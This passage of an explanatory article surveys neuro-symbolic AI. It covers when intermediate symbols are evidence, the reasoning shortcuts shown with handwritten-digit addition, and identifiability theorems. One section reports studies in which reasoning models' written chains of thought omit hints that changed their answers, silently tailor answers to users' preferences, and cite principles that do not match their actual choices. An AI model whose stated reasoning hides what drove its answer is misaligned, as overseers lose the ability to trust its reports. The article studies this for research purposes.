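# Neuro-symbolic AI and the reliability of its intermediate reasoning states

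## Neuro-symbolic systems and what makes an intermediate state evidence

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted by training on examples. Symbolic reasoning applies rules to statements with a fixed form, such as "the item is damaged" or "if an item is damaged, refund its price". Usually, the network turns an image or free text into symbols, and then rules, a program or a solver work out the answer from those symbols. A solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together.

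The symbols in between form the system's intermediate state. Much of the field's appeal comes from people being able to read this state, since developers and auditors would like to treat it as evidence of why the system gave its output. Sometimes they can, depending on how the network produced the symbols and how the rest of the system used them.

### What networks and symbols are each good at

Neural networks do well with categories that have no sharp boundaries. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (Yang, 2026) gives the example of near-synonyms, where similarity in meaning is a matter of degree and no finite list of rules settles it. A network learns such similarities from examples and interpolates between them. A hash (a short code computed from a file) is different because a result that is off by one character is wrong.

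What a network has learned is hard to read. At each layer, its state is a list of d numbers, and a concept typically corresponds to a direction in the d-dimensional space of such lists rather than to a single number. Only d directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with d. Large language models use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent far more concepts than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. As a result, each number contributes to many concepts and means little by itself.

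Researchers have tools for separating the directions in a trained model, but Yang objects that these tools introduce approximation errors and that developers usually drop them when they deploy the model. A related worry applies to LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that explain a prediction by fitting a simple model around it. The user reads a description of the simple model, and *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the mismatch between that model and the original a fidelity gap.

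Symbolic systems have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Solvers can handle problems with millions of variables that no human could work through, as *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) points out, and every step follows a stated rule. But somebody must first write down the facts and rules, and cases keep arising that they left out. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) uses the customary term for this problem, brittleness. Raw perception is even harder to cover with written rules. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) gives the example of a black-and-white image of 16 × 16 pixels, which has 2^256 possible configurations, roughly 10^77. Yang also points to Cyc, a project that began encoding general knowledge by hand in the 1980s, as a sign that human experts cannot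 build a universal symbol system from scratch.

The obvious way to combine neural and symbolic components is to have each do what it is good at. *Neurosymbolic AI* (Szeider, 2026) describes the current version, which pairs language models that are fluent but unreliable at exact reasoning with solvers that are precise but rigid.

### One request through the pipeline

Yang illustrates the joined design with a customer-service system that handles refunds. Suppose a customer writes that a kettle, bought for 40 euros, arrived twelve days ago with a cracked lid, and attaches a photo. The concept extractor, which is the neural part, processes the email and the photo and fills in a short form:

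- damaged: true
- days since delivery: 12
- price: 40

This form is the intermediate state. Each line is a concept, a named symbol that stands for a property of the input. The symbolic reasoning component applies the shop's rule that a damaged item delivered no more than 30 days ago gets a full refund, and outputs 40. In Yang's version, the refund amount is a checkpoint where a person can inspect or change it, because errors there cost the company money.

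Real extractors mostly output probabilities, such as 0.9 for "damaged", and a probabilistic reasoning component combines them according to the rules. Marra and colleagues use the values 0.7 and 0.2 as an example. If these are the probabilities of independent events, the probability of both is their product, 0.14. An explicit probabilistic program computes that product, but a generic neural network could learn some other combination, and forcing its output to lie between 0 and 1 would not fix the error.

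In many systems, the developers label only the final outputs for training (this email led to a refund of 40), not which items were damaged. The extractor then receives correction only through the rule, so training does not correct any use of the symbol "damaged" that produces the right refunds.

### Kautz's six types

Some neuro-symbolic systems have no human-readable form. The computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted neuro-symbolic designs into six types in a 2020 talk, and researchers still use his list, although rival schemes have since appeared.

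| Type | Arrangement | Example | Readable state at the moment of use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An ordinary neural network with symbols, such as words, going in and coming out | A plain language model | No, only input and output |
| 2 | A symbolic problem solver that calls a network for guidance | AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program | Yes: positions and a search tree |
| 3 | A network and a reasoning component that work side by side and pass results across | DeepProbLog, a probabilistic logic language with neural parts | Yes: the predicted concepts |
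| 4 | A network whose training material comes from symbolic rules | A network that learned integration from computer-algebra examples | No, the rules served only in training |
| 5 | A network whose training penalises broken rules | Logic Tensor Networks | Named outputs at most; the rules served in training |
| 6 | A full symbolic reasoner inside a neural one | None, according to Kautz | Open |

The boundaries between types are unclear. Types 4 and 5 began under one heading, and *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?* (2022) reports that Kautz split them after the talk into knowledge compiled into the weights and knowledge compiled into the loss (the error score that training tries to reduce). Scaraggi and colleagues put both weights and loss under Type 5. Garcez and Lamb (2020), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, describe Type 5 as a soft constraint on the loss, meaning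 that training penalises violations but does not rule them out. The network can still accept a violation in exchange for a gain elsewhere, and nothing enforces the rule on a new input. Belle and Marcus, who favour the approach, concede that a network may violate such rules once training ends.

Types 2 and 3 are the relevant ones for anyone who wants evidence about a particular output. Marra and colleagues make the same distinction without Kautz's numbers. People can inspect a system's reasoning on each input if its symbolic part stays explicit, but not if the rules appear only in the training objective. Type 2 systems are only partly inspectable. Anyone can read AlphaGo's search tree, for example, but the network's estimate of which move looks promising is as opaque as any other network's.

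### Two claims inside one "because"

An attribution is a claim about which input, concept, rule, component or step produced an output. "The shop refunded 40 euros because the kettle was damaged" contains two attributions. The first is that the output followed from the state, meaning that the form held "damaged: true" and the rule turned this into a refund. The second is that the state followed from the right features of the input, meaning that the extractor wrote "damaged: true" because of the cracked lid.

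The two steps need different tests. To test the step from state to output, an auditor can rerun the rule, or change "damaged" to false and check that the refund drops to zero. To test the step from input to state, the auditor has to change the input by swapping in a photo of an intact lid and editing the complaint to match, while leaving the rest of the email alone. If "damaged" stays true, something other than the damage produced that value.

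Marra and colleagues write that explanations taken from a symbolic system's trace are "faithful to the explicit symbolic computation" but do not explain how the network produced its symbols. Explaining that requires separate methods, such as identifying circuits inside the network. They consider a neuro-symbolic model interpretable only if the symbolic reasoning stays within bounded complexity and the symbols mean the same thing in the network and in the rules. The limit on complexity matters because a derivation with a million steps is explicit but too long for anyone to read.

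### Four questions to put to the state

A symbol may not track what its name suggests. Suppose that in the shop's past records, nearly everyone with a broken item attached a photo and hardly anyone else did. An extractor trained only on refund amounts could learn to set "damaged" to true whenever a photo is present. The refunds would be correct and the rule would hold every time, but "damaged" would actually mean "photo attached". This is called a reasoning shortcut. A rule can also differ from the policy it is meant to encode. If the policy promised thirty working days and a programmer typed 30 days, the formalization (the translation of ordinary language into logic or code) is unfaithful, even if the machine applies it without error.

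The second question is whether the system computed its output from the state alone. Even when the symbols are sound, the system may have used other information. Suppose the extractor gives 0.97 for "damaged" when the customer is angry and 0.81 when the customer is polite, for equally broken kettles. A reasoning component that learns from data could pick up the difference and pay angry customers more, while the form would show only a number beside the word "damaged". Researchers call this leakage. The same failure can happen more directly if a language model sets the final amount with the original email still in view.

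Symbolic machinery is useful mainly because it keeps the reasoning steps valid. A rule engine will not conclude that a delivery 41 days ago falls within a 30-day limit. A language model asked to apply the policy in prose might, and the mistake could read as smoothly as a correct sentence. Checking that each step follows the rules is therefore important when a network writes the derivation, and much less important when a solver carries it out.

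The last step is the report. Most users never see the form, only a message about it. Suppose the log records that the damage rule fired, but a language model then writes to the customer that the refund is a thank-you for years of loyalty. The message gives the wrong reason for the refund, even though the process itself worked correctly. An auditor who reads only messages will never notice the error.

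### Auditing frameworks and checkpoints

Guo and colleagues reviewed 150 papers on neuro-symbolic systems in medicine, finance, autonomous vehicles and similar fields, and organised them by whether each design allows an auditor verification, traceability or correction. Verification means proving that a system keeps to a given rule. Traceability means logging the exact, human-readable chain of reasoning behind a decision. Correction means changing the system's behaviour without retraining it, for instance by editing a rule or adding a shield, a symbolic layer that overrides unsafe actions. They chose this approach because existing standards, such as the risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST, mostly check that a company has procedures and seldom examine individual decisions.

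All three capabilities would be useful in the refund system. The shop could prove that no refund exceeds the price, whatever the form contains. It could log which rule fired for each customer, and it could cut the limit from 30 days to 14 with immediate effect. But all three start from the completed form. If "damaged" actually tracks whether a photo is present, the proof will still hold, the log will still look orderly, and editing the refund rule won't fix the extractor. None of the three capabilities, as Guo and colleagues define them, directly concerns what the symbols mean. Marra and colleagues do address meaning, holding that a guarantee covers what the user intended only if the formal specification captures that intention and the model's computations respect the meaning of the symbols.

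Yang's proposal is more architectural. A model should pass through several intermediate checkpoints before producing an output, and each checkpoint must meet two conditions. People must be able to understand it without an outside tool to interpret it, and changing its value must change the computation downstream. The second condition amounts to requiring sole use, or at least real use, so it excludes explanations that the model produces alongside its answer and never uses. Yang asks for several checkpoints because one shows only a single point in a longer computation, which is too little to locate the step that went wrong. A good example is NLProlog, which reasons in proof steps written with named predicates and uses a neural network within each step to score how similar two terms are.

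This argument depends mainly on the step from state to output. Yang accepts that an opaque sub-computation fills in the checkpoint's value, and treats the checkpoint's name as settled by a schema that people define in advance. But the schema only specifies what the symbol should mean. Whether the network uses it that way is an empirical question, and overwriting the checkpoint cannot test this because the intervention starts downstream of the extractor. Yang also lists practical obstacles: most existing systems have a small neural part, serve one domain and follow a fixed workflow.

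### How written reasoning compares

Many large language models now produce another kind of readable intermediate state, a chain of thought, by writing out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. A chain of thought needs no schema and is far more flexible than a form with fixed fields. However, nothing in the design ensures that the answer depends on this text, or that the text mentions what did determine the answer.

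The standard test plants a hint in a multiple-choice question, picks out the cases where the hint changes the model's answer, and checks whether the written reasoning acknowledges it. In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful reasoning, which leaves out the hint, tended to be longer than faithful reasoning. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the method to 12 open-weight reasoning models (models whose weights anyone can download), with 498 questions, six kinds of hint and 41,832 runs. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, and was only 53.9% for sycophancy hints, which play on the tendency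 to side with the user.

These percentages depend partly on the classification method. In earlier work, Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Comparing figures from different studies is therefore risky, though a range from 40% to 90% under one method is too wide to be an artefact of the classifier.

The answer the user sees can also differ from the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had swayed the model. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning text mentioned the hint but the visible answer did not. Both mentioned it in 32.4% of cases, neither did in 11.8%, and only the answer did in 0.5%. The study detected mentions by keyword, so a mention does not necessarily admit the hint's influence. Still, this is the failure of the loyalty message on a large scale, with the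 report omitting what the record contains.

Exam questions with hints are very different from how people use these models. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested a setting closer to that of agents, which are models that act through tools. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which opinions differ, with a cue about the user's preference. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in material returned by a tool, and it either stated the preference or left the model to infer it from, say, a browsing history. The reasoning had to record a decision to tailor the answer, not just mention the cue. If F is the share of cued answers that follow the preference, and V is the share of those whose reasoning records the decision, then the share of cued answers that are silently tailored is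 F × (1 − V).

On all 15 models, V was lower for cues from tools than for cues in the user's message, and lower for implied preferences than for stated ones. The gap in V between message and tool cues ranged from 0.08 to 0.77. Instructing the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the difference in silent tailoring on seven models and widened it on four. On several of the seven, the difference narrowed mostly because silent tailoring to cues in the user's message increased, which is not an improvement. A second language model detected tailoring only moderately well. Giving it access to the reasoning raised detection slightly for cues in the message and not measurably for cues from tools.

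*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case on the other side. It argues that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on a similar input. The researchers showed a predictor model one answer from the studied model, such as a heart-disease diagnosis, and asked it to predict the studied model's answer for a patient who differed in one or two features, first without the studied model's explanation and then with it. If A is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and B its accuracy with it, the score is (B − A) / (1 − A), the fraction of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the score is 0.3. The results show that the explanations contain real information about how the models decide. Across 18 leading models the scores lay between 0.11 and 0.37, and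 a model's own explanations improved predictions more than explanations of the same behaviour written by other models, even stronger ones.

In the same experiments, 5 to 15% of explanations led every predictor to guess wrong. Asked to choose between killing four men by inaction and four women by swerving, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose inaction and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, although an auditor who had accepted the stated principle would have predicted inaction again.

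Written reasoning is useful evidence, but its strength is uncertain and varies with the model, the cue and the channel. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. A symbolic state has a clear advantage over written reasoning when it is the only input to a solver, because the answer then depends on it by construction. This advantage does not extend to the neural network that extracts the state, whose reason for writing "damaged" is as hidden as a language model's reason for preferring option C.

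### Whether the symbolic part is needed

Belle and Marcus argue that neuro-symbolic designs are the most promising route to AI that is both capable and trustworthy, and perhaps the only one. They say purely neural systems struggle with structured reasoning, need a great deal of data, incorporate expert knowledge poorly, perform worse when conditions change, and can always produce an output that breaks a constraint. They reject the view that scaling up networks and data will fix these problems. They also write that symbolic parts are likely necessary but not sufficient, and that formal methods miss harms that nobody can quantify.

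The opposing case rests mostly on results. Learned systems don't need hand-written rules, and they have often scored higher. Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, compared seven neuro-symbolic systems from the literature up to 2024 with neural competitors on tasks such as checking claims and answering questions about 3D scenes. Five of the seven trailed, by 3.7 to 20 points. One of the two that led was scored more leniently than GPT-3.5, because it was marked correct if either of its top two answers was right, while GPT-3.5 was allowed only one answer. Delvecchio and colleagues attribute much of the deficit to the vast unlabelled data that neural models can exploit.

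The evidence on accuracy has shifted towards the scaling side. The studies of faulty reasoning that Belle and Marcus cite tested models from 2022 to 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 reason far better. The argument that symbols are needed because networks are bad at logic gets weaker each year. The argument that symbols can provide guarantees holds up better, since a network that is right 99.9% of the time still offers no proof that its next answer is correct. Whether a guarantee is worth the cost of building and maintaining a symbolic part depends on the application, and for film recommendations it plainly isn't.

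Meanwhile, the two camps have gradually come to share tools. Marra and colleagues observe that symbolic methods are already central to leading models, which call solvers, theorem provers and proof checkers when in use and learn from them during training. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) analyses language models with tools as neuro-symbolic systems. Belle and Marcus count code interpreters as part of the neuro-symbolic approach, though they grant in a footnote that a Python interpreter may not qualify in quite the same way as a logic solver. Kautz has also moved in this direction. The University of Virginia's *Neurosymbolic Reasoning* page, on giving language models formal reasoning tools, lists a 2025 article by Kautz called "Tools Are All You Need". The remaining dispute is mostly over whether the engineer or the model decides when the symbolic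 part runs.

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, must have every proof verified by the proof checker Lean, so the correctness of the finished proof does not depend on trusting the network. Chiatti and colleagues note, however, that the system cannot explain why it proposed a particular lemma. A general-purpose model that chooses when to call a solver gives weaker assurance. Chiatti and colleagues describe both its choice of tool and its handling of the results as often brittle. Even when the solver's log contains no errors, the model may misread the result or base its answer on something else.

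## Adding handwritten digits from images

In the field's standard small test, the network does not control when the rule runs. The system receives two images of handwritten digits, for example a 4 and a 5, and has to output their sum, 9. It trains on thousands of such pairs, each labelled only with the sum and not with the individual digits. The two digits are the intermediate state and addition is the rule. Because digits are easy to recognise and addition is well defined, a wrong state is easy to spot, which makes the task useful for studying whether symbols have the meanings their names imply.

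*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) introduced the task and the logic programming language named in its title. The program has one rule: images X and Y add up to Z if X shows the digit N1, Y shows the digit N2, and Z = N1 + N2. Training never changes this rule. For each image, a neural network supplies the facts about digits as ten probabilities, one for each digit from 0 to 9. An ordinary network would instead classify each pair of images directly as one of 19 possible sums and have to learn addition from the examples.

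Writing the rule down also allows the digit classifier to be reused, without further training, in a program that adds numbers of several digits. Researchers still use multi-digit addition as a benchmark. *DeepProofLog* (2025) creates its examples by grouping the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits, into pairs of N-digit numbers. Each image appears only once, so there are 3,000 training examples for ten-digit numbers.

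### How DeepProbLog computes a sum

Let x be the input, c an assignment of values to all the concepts (here, a pair of digits) and y an output label (here, a sum). DeepProbLog computes

P(y | x) = Σ P(c | x), summed over every c from which the rule derives y.

The probability of a sum is the total probability of all the digit pairs that add up to it, and other pairs contribute zero.

Suppose the network assigns the first image a probability of 0.9 of being a 4 and 0.1 of being a 9, and the second a probability of 0.8 of being a 5 and 0.2 of being a 0. It classifies the images independently, so the probability of each pair of digits is the product of their individual probabilities.

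| First image | Second image | Sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 9 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| 9 | 5 | 14 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 |

Two of the pairs add up to 9, so the probability of 9 is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, and the system outputs 9.

Listing every pair works for single digits, but two N-digit numbers have 10^(2N) possible readings. DeepProbLog therefore collects the instances of the rule that bear on the question and combines them into one logical formula. It then compiles the formula into a diagram that multiplies probabilities at "and" nodes and adds them at "or" nodes. The diagram can be far smaller than the full list, though in the worst case it is not. *DeepProofLog* adds column by column, as people do on paper, and tracks only the probability of a carry.

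Training adjusts the network's weights to make the correct sums more probable. In *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), an extended version of the first paper, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues say that one benefit of using probabilities is having a clear quantity to optimise, the probability of the training examples.

In the example, knowing that the sum is 9 raises the probability that the first image is a 4 from 0.9 to 0.97, and the probability that the second is a 5 from 0.8 to 0.97. Training pushes the network's outputs towards these updated values. Marra and colleagues describe EM-NeSy, a method that explicitly uses the updated probabilities as training targets. Under exact inference, it gives the same gradient (the direction in which training changes the weights) as the usual approach.

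So the network learns from its own predictions after the rule has filtered them. If it had initially assigned 90% probability to a 3 and 80% to a 6, the label 9 would have strengthened that reading in the same way.

### Which digits produced the output

The 0.97 in this example is also an attribution. Dividing the probability of a digit pair by the probability of the sum gives that pair's share of the output. The share is 0.72 / 0.74, or 97%, for 4 + 5, and the remaining 3% comes from 9 + 0.

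Intervening on the state supports the same conclusion. If an auditor sets the first digit to 9 with certainty, the probability that the sum is 9 falls from 0.74 to 0.2, and the output changes to 14.

The shares matter most when the network is unsure. Suppose it gives each image a 0.4 probability of being a 1, 0.3 of being a 2 and 0.3 of being a 3. The most probable sum is then 4, with probability 0.33. The pairs 1 + 3 and 3 + 1 each contribute 36% of that probability, and 2 + 2 contributes 27%. No single pair produced the answer, and explaining it by the most probable digit in each image would give the false equation 1 + 1 = 4.

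These shares are exact because DeepProbLog computes the sum from the digit probabilities alone. But they cover only the step from state to output, so they can't be used to tell whether the images show a 4 and a 5.

### Three other ways to use the rule

Semantic loss turns DeepProbLog's sum into a penalty. A network predicts both the digits and their total, and training adds a weighted penalty to the ordinary error on the total. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the combined probability of all digit pairs that fit the label, about 0.30 in the example above. After training, the system doesn't use the rule. Its answer is the network's own prediction of the total, so the 97% share would describe a calculation the system doesn't perform.

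Logic tensor networks turn the rule into arithmetic on degrees of truth between 0 and 1. In the usual version, the degree of truth of "A and B" is the product of the two degrees, and training pushes that of the whole rule towards 1. One drawback is that logically equivalent statements can get different values. If A is true to degree 0.7, "A and A" is true only to degree 0.49. Kautz's list puts these networks under Type 5, where rules are used only in training. However, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that also uses the rule after training. It takes the most probable digits and picks the total that best satisfies the rule. In the example with 1, 2 and 3, it would answer 2, whereas DeepProbLog answers 4.

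Abductive learning infers the digits from the label, which gives only their sum. Suppose the network predicts a 4 and a 6 but the label is 9. The system searches for the pair of digits that adds up to 9 and is closest to the network's prediction, by a distance measure the developer chose. Both 4 + 5 and 3 + 6 are one correction away, and the addition rule gives no reason to prefer either. The system then trains the network on the pair it selects as if a person had labelled the images. After training, the system still applies the addition rule to whatever digits the network predicts.

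When the network assigns each image to a single digit with probability 1 and has fitted the training labels, all four methods give the same answers on the training pairs. An incorrect mapping from images to digits that fits every label under one method therefore also fits them under the other three, so switching methods does not remove it.

### Sixty readings of four digits

Suppose the training data contain only two kinds of pair, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, and that one network classifies each image separately, always assigning the same digit to the same numeral. It can assign any digit to images of a 4, as long as the digit it assigns to images of a 5 brings the total to 9. That allows ten options (0 and 9, 1 and 8, and so on). The digits for the 3 and the 2 must total 5, which allows six. The choices are independent, so 10 × 6 = 60 assignments fit the data perfectly, but only one of them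 is the intended one.

Marconato and colleagues describe one of the other 59. The network reads every 4 as a 3, every 5 as a 6, every 3 as a 1 and every 2 as a 4. All the training sums come out right, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. DeepProbLog would attribute the first sum to "3 + 6" with a share of 100%, which would correctly describe the computation. The error appears only in new uses. The system outputs 4 instead of 7 when shown a 4 and a 3. If a developer reuses the digit classifier for multiplication, 4 × 5 comes out as 18.

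Examples with different pairs of digits would reduce the number of possible readings. More pictures of the same pairs wouldn't help, because all sixty readings already fit them. Adding the example 4 + 4 = 8 forces the network to read a 4 as a 4, which also determines how it reads a 5 and leaves six readings. Then adding 3 + 3 = 6 determines how it reads a 3 and a 2, leaving only the intended reading.

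In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) tested whether training actually produces such errors. They used a version of the task that includes 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with only even digits and eight with only odd ones. The even pairs are 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8, and the odd pairs are 1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9, each in both orders.

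The network can misread every digit and still satisfy all 16 of these sums. It does so if it labels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 1, 3, 5, 5 and 7, and labels 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 as 2, 4, 4, 6 and 8, respectively.

The researchers trained each system ten times and scored it with F1, a measure of classification quality that runs here from 0 to 100.

| System | F1 on sums | F1 on digits |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
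| Semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Logic tensor networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |

Random guessing would identify the digits more accurately than this. Judged only on their sums, two of the three systems would have seemed nearly perfect.

### Defining and counting reasoning shortcuts

The formal definition compares the concepts an input really contains with those the system reports. Let g be the true concepts, such as (4, 5), and let β be the rule that turns concepts into a label. Let α(g) be what the extractor reports on average for inputs whose true concepts are g. The mapping α is a reasoning shortcut if it meets three conditions:

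- α is not the identity, meaning that for some g the system reports something other than g.
- The network is capable of learning an extractor that produces α.
- β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in the training data.

The last condition covers only combinations in the training data, so a system that reads all of those correctly but misreads a new combination also counts as having a shortcut.

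Marconato and colleagues use this definition to count deterministic shortcuts, for which α(g) is always a single definite assignment. They count the learnable mappings that satisfy the last condition and subtract one for the identity. In the example with two pairs, this gives 60 − 1 = 59.

Their counting theorem rests on three assumptions about the data. The true concepts must contain everything in the input that is relevant to the label, and the labels must follow the given rule. Each input must determine its concepts, which rules out a scrawl that could be a 4 or a 9. Each combination of concepts must also determine a single label. Digit addition meets all three assumptions if the handwriting is clear.

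The number of mappings that fit the data depends heavily on how the network reads its input. If it takes in both images at once, it can output any pair with the same sum as the correct pair. Ten pairs add up to 9, and the network can map each of them to any of the ten, which gives 10^10 possibilities for that sum alone. In general, a label shared by M combinations multiplies the count by M^M. The table gives the counts, including the intended mapping. In the last column, one network reads every image or bit separately.

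| Task and training data | Read together | Read separately |
|---|---|---|
| Digit addition, all 100 pairs | about 4.7 × 10^78 | 1 |
| Digit addition, the 16 even or odd pairs | not counted here | 36 |
| Whether two bits differ, all 4 cases | 16 | 2 |
| Whether three bits contain an odd number of ones, all 8 cases | 65,536 | 1 |

The figure of 36 comes from solving the equations for the 16 pairs. Each half leaves one digit free, and that digit can take six values before another digit falls outside the range 0 to 9. Marconato and colleagues incorrectly give seven values for each half.

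Reading the images separately makes such a difference because the data include pairs of equal digits. If the network reads both images in the same way and the data include c + c = 2c for every digit c, only one reading is possible. The same argument works for three bits but fails for two, because swapping 0 and 1 throughout never changes whether two bits differ. A system can therefore misread every bit and still give the correct answer every time.

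Experimental results are consistent with the count. Marconato and colleagues trained systems on all 100 digit pairs and kept 30 near-perfect runs for each method. When the network read both images together, shortcuts appeared in 96.7% of runs for DeepProbLog, 82.9% for semantic loss and 100% for logic tensor networks, compared with 0% for all three when it read the images separately. DeepProbLog's original design applies one digit classifier to each image, so it avoids these shortcuts on the standard benchmark. They arise when the architecture changes or the data lack pairs needed to rule them out.

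### When a perfect fit fixes the digits

The count so far leaves out shortcuts that hedge. A network that reads both images together could put half its probability on (4, 5) and half on (3, 6), and the sum would still be 9 with certainty. Two deterministic mappings that fit the data can be mixed in any proportion, so they give rise to infinitely many such mixtures. (A network that judges the images independently cannot express this one. If it is torn between 4 and 3 for the first image and between 5 and 6 for the second, it also gives some probability to 4 + 6 and 3 + 5.)

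An identifiability theorem, which Marconato and colleagues restate in their overview, shows when counting only the deterministic shortcuts is enough. If there are none, every system that fits the labels as well as possible has learned the true concepts.

The theorem makes the same three assumptions about the data and one more, called extremality, about the reasoning component. Extremality requires that when probability is split between two combinations with different labels, every label is less probable than it would be under whichever of the two combinations favours it more. DeepProbLog and semantic loss satisfy this. In both, if the network splits its probability between 0 + 1 and 0 + 2, neither 1 nor 2 can reach probability one. Logic tensor networks satisfy it for some choices of fuzzy operators. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, so by itself it guarantees nothing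 about a system that is right 98% of the time.

Without restrictions on the extractor, the condition is very hard to meet. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, assume noiseless examples of every possible combination of concepts and an extractor that can learn any mapping. Under these assumptions, labels identify the concepts only if each label follows from exactly one combination. Addition doesn't meet this requirement, since ten pairs of digits sum to 9. Labelling a 4 and a 5 with the two-digit number 45 instead of their sum would meet it, but that label already gives both digits.

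### What an imperfect fit says about the digits

Real systems train on limited data and make some errors, so it is more practical to ask whether a low error rate on sums implies a low error rate on digits. Marconato and colleagues bring together two results on this question, and the implication holds under the assumptions of one but not the other.

The negative result is a 2024 theorem by Yang and colleagues. It uses a quantity called knowledge complexity, the average number of concept combinations that a label rules out. With 100 digit pairs, the maximum is 99, which would require every sum to have only one possible pair. Addition rules out 93.3 on average if all pairs are equally common. Whenever knowledge complexity is below the maximum, some extractor has no error on labels but unlimited error on concepts. The error is measured logarithmically, so it grows without bound as the probability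 given to the true digits approaches zero.

The theorem assumes that the true concepts account for the labels and that the extractor can learn any mapping. It shows that an extractor can badly misread the digits and still produce the right labels, but it does not show that training will find such an extractor. In this setting, label accuracy alone cannot guarantee that the digits are read correctly.

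The positive result, by Wang and colleagues in 2023, requires the same network to read each of k images separately. The rule must also be k-unambiguous, meaning that k copies of one digit never give the same label as k copies of another. Addition meets this condition because c + c is different for every digit c. As the error rate on labels approaches zero, the error rate on digits is then at most proportional to the k-th root of the label error rate.

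The k-th root comes from examples in which the network misreads every image in the same way. Suppose a fraction r of all images show some digit c that the network misreads as some other digit d. If the images are drawn independently, all k images in an example are of this kind with probability r^k, and k-unambiguity then guarantees that the predicted label is wrong. The label error is therefore at least r^k, so r is at most the k-th root of the label error.

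This argument depends on equal digits appearing together in the training data. The overview states the bound for any distribution of training data, but its own example with 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 contradicts this. In that example, one network reads each image separately and the rule is addition, yet the system can get every sum right and every digit wrong. The even and odd pairs fail for the same reason.

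The bound yields a guarantee about learning from a finite sample if, in addition, some extractor in the family achieves zero label error and the family has a finite Natarajan dimension, a measure of how many different ways it can sort inputs into classes. The number of examples needed then grows roughly as 1/ε^k, where ε is the acceptable digit error.

This guarantee is reasonable for two images. Leaving constants aside, a label error of 1 in 10,000 limits the digit error to about 1 in 100. For two five-digit numbers, where k is 10, even a label error of 1 in 10 billion would only limit the digit error to about 1 in 10. Real classifiers may do much better than this worst case, but the guarantee is of little use for numbers that long.

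A finer analysis by He and Li in 2025 treats the labels as constraints and examines all the readings that satisfy them. The error that remains with unlimited data depends on how much those readings disagree. The analysis is useful because a task can be safe for some concepts and unsafe for others. For example, six readings satisfy the labels for the pairs 4 + 5, 3 + 2 and 4 + 4. All six agree on the 4 and the 5, so only the 3 and the 2 are in doubt.

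### When the sum is also an image

In all of these tasks the label is a known number, which provides information about the digits from outside the network. Marra and colleagues describe a version without such a label. The system receives three images and is trained only on the rule that the first two digits must add up to the third. It can satisfy this rule by reading every image as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0.

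There are very few shortcuts in this case. Suppose one network reads each image separately and the data include every sum up to 9. Since 0 + 0 = 0, the network must read a 0 as 0. If it reads a 1 as some digit t, then it must read a 2 as 2t because 1 + 1 = 2, and so on up to 9t for a 9. No digit exceeds 9, so t can only be 0 or 1. If t is 1, every reading is correct. If t is 0, the network reads every digit as 0, which is the only shortcut.

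Having one shortcut rather than 59 does not make the task much safer, because this one satisfies the rules on every input without requiring the network to learn anything about handwriting. A single image labelled as a 1 would rule it out. Most applications have no remedy this easy, since they involve more concepts, and labelling concepts or adding a second task takes more work.

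## Deciding when a car must stop

In 2020, Xu and colleagues released BDD-OIA, a dataset of dashcam images labelled with whether it is safe to move forward, stop, turn left or turn right. A neuro-symbolic system has to infer the safe actions from 21 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether there is a green light, a stop sign or a pedestrian. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) includes the dataset in rsbench, a collection of tasks for studying reasoning shortcuts. It lists 16,082 images for training, 2,270 for validation and 4,572 for testing.

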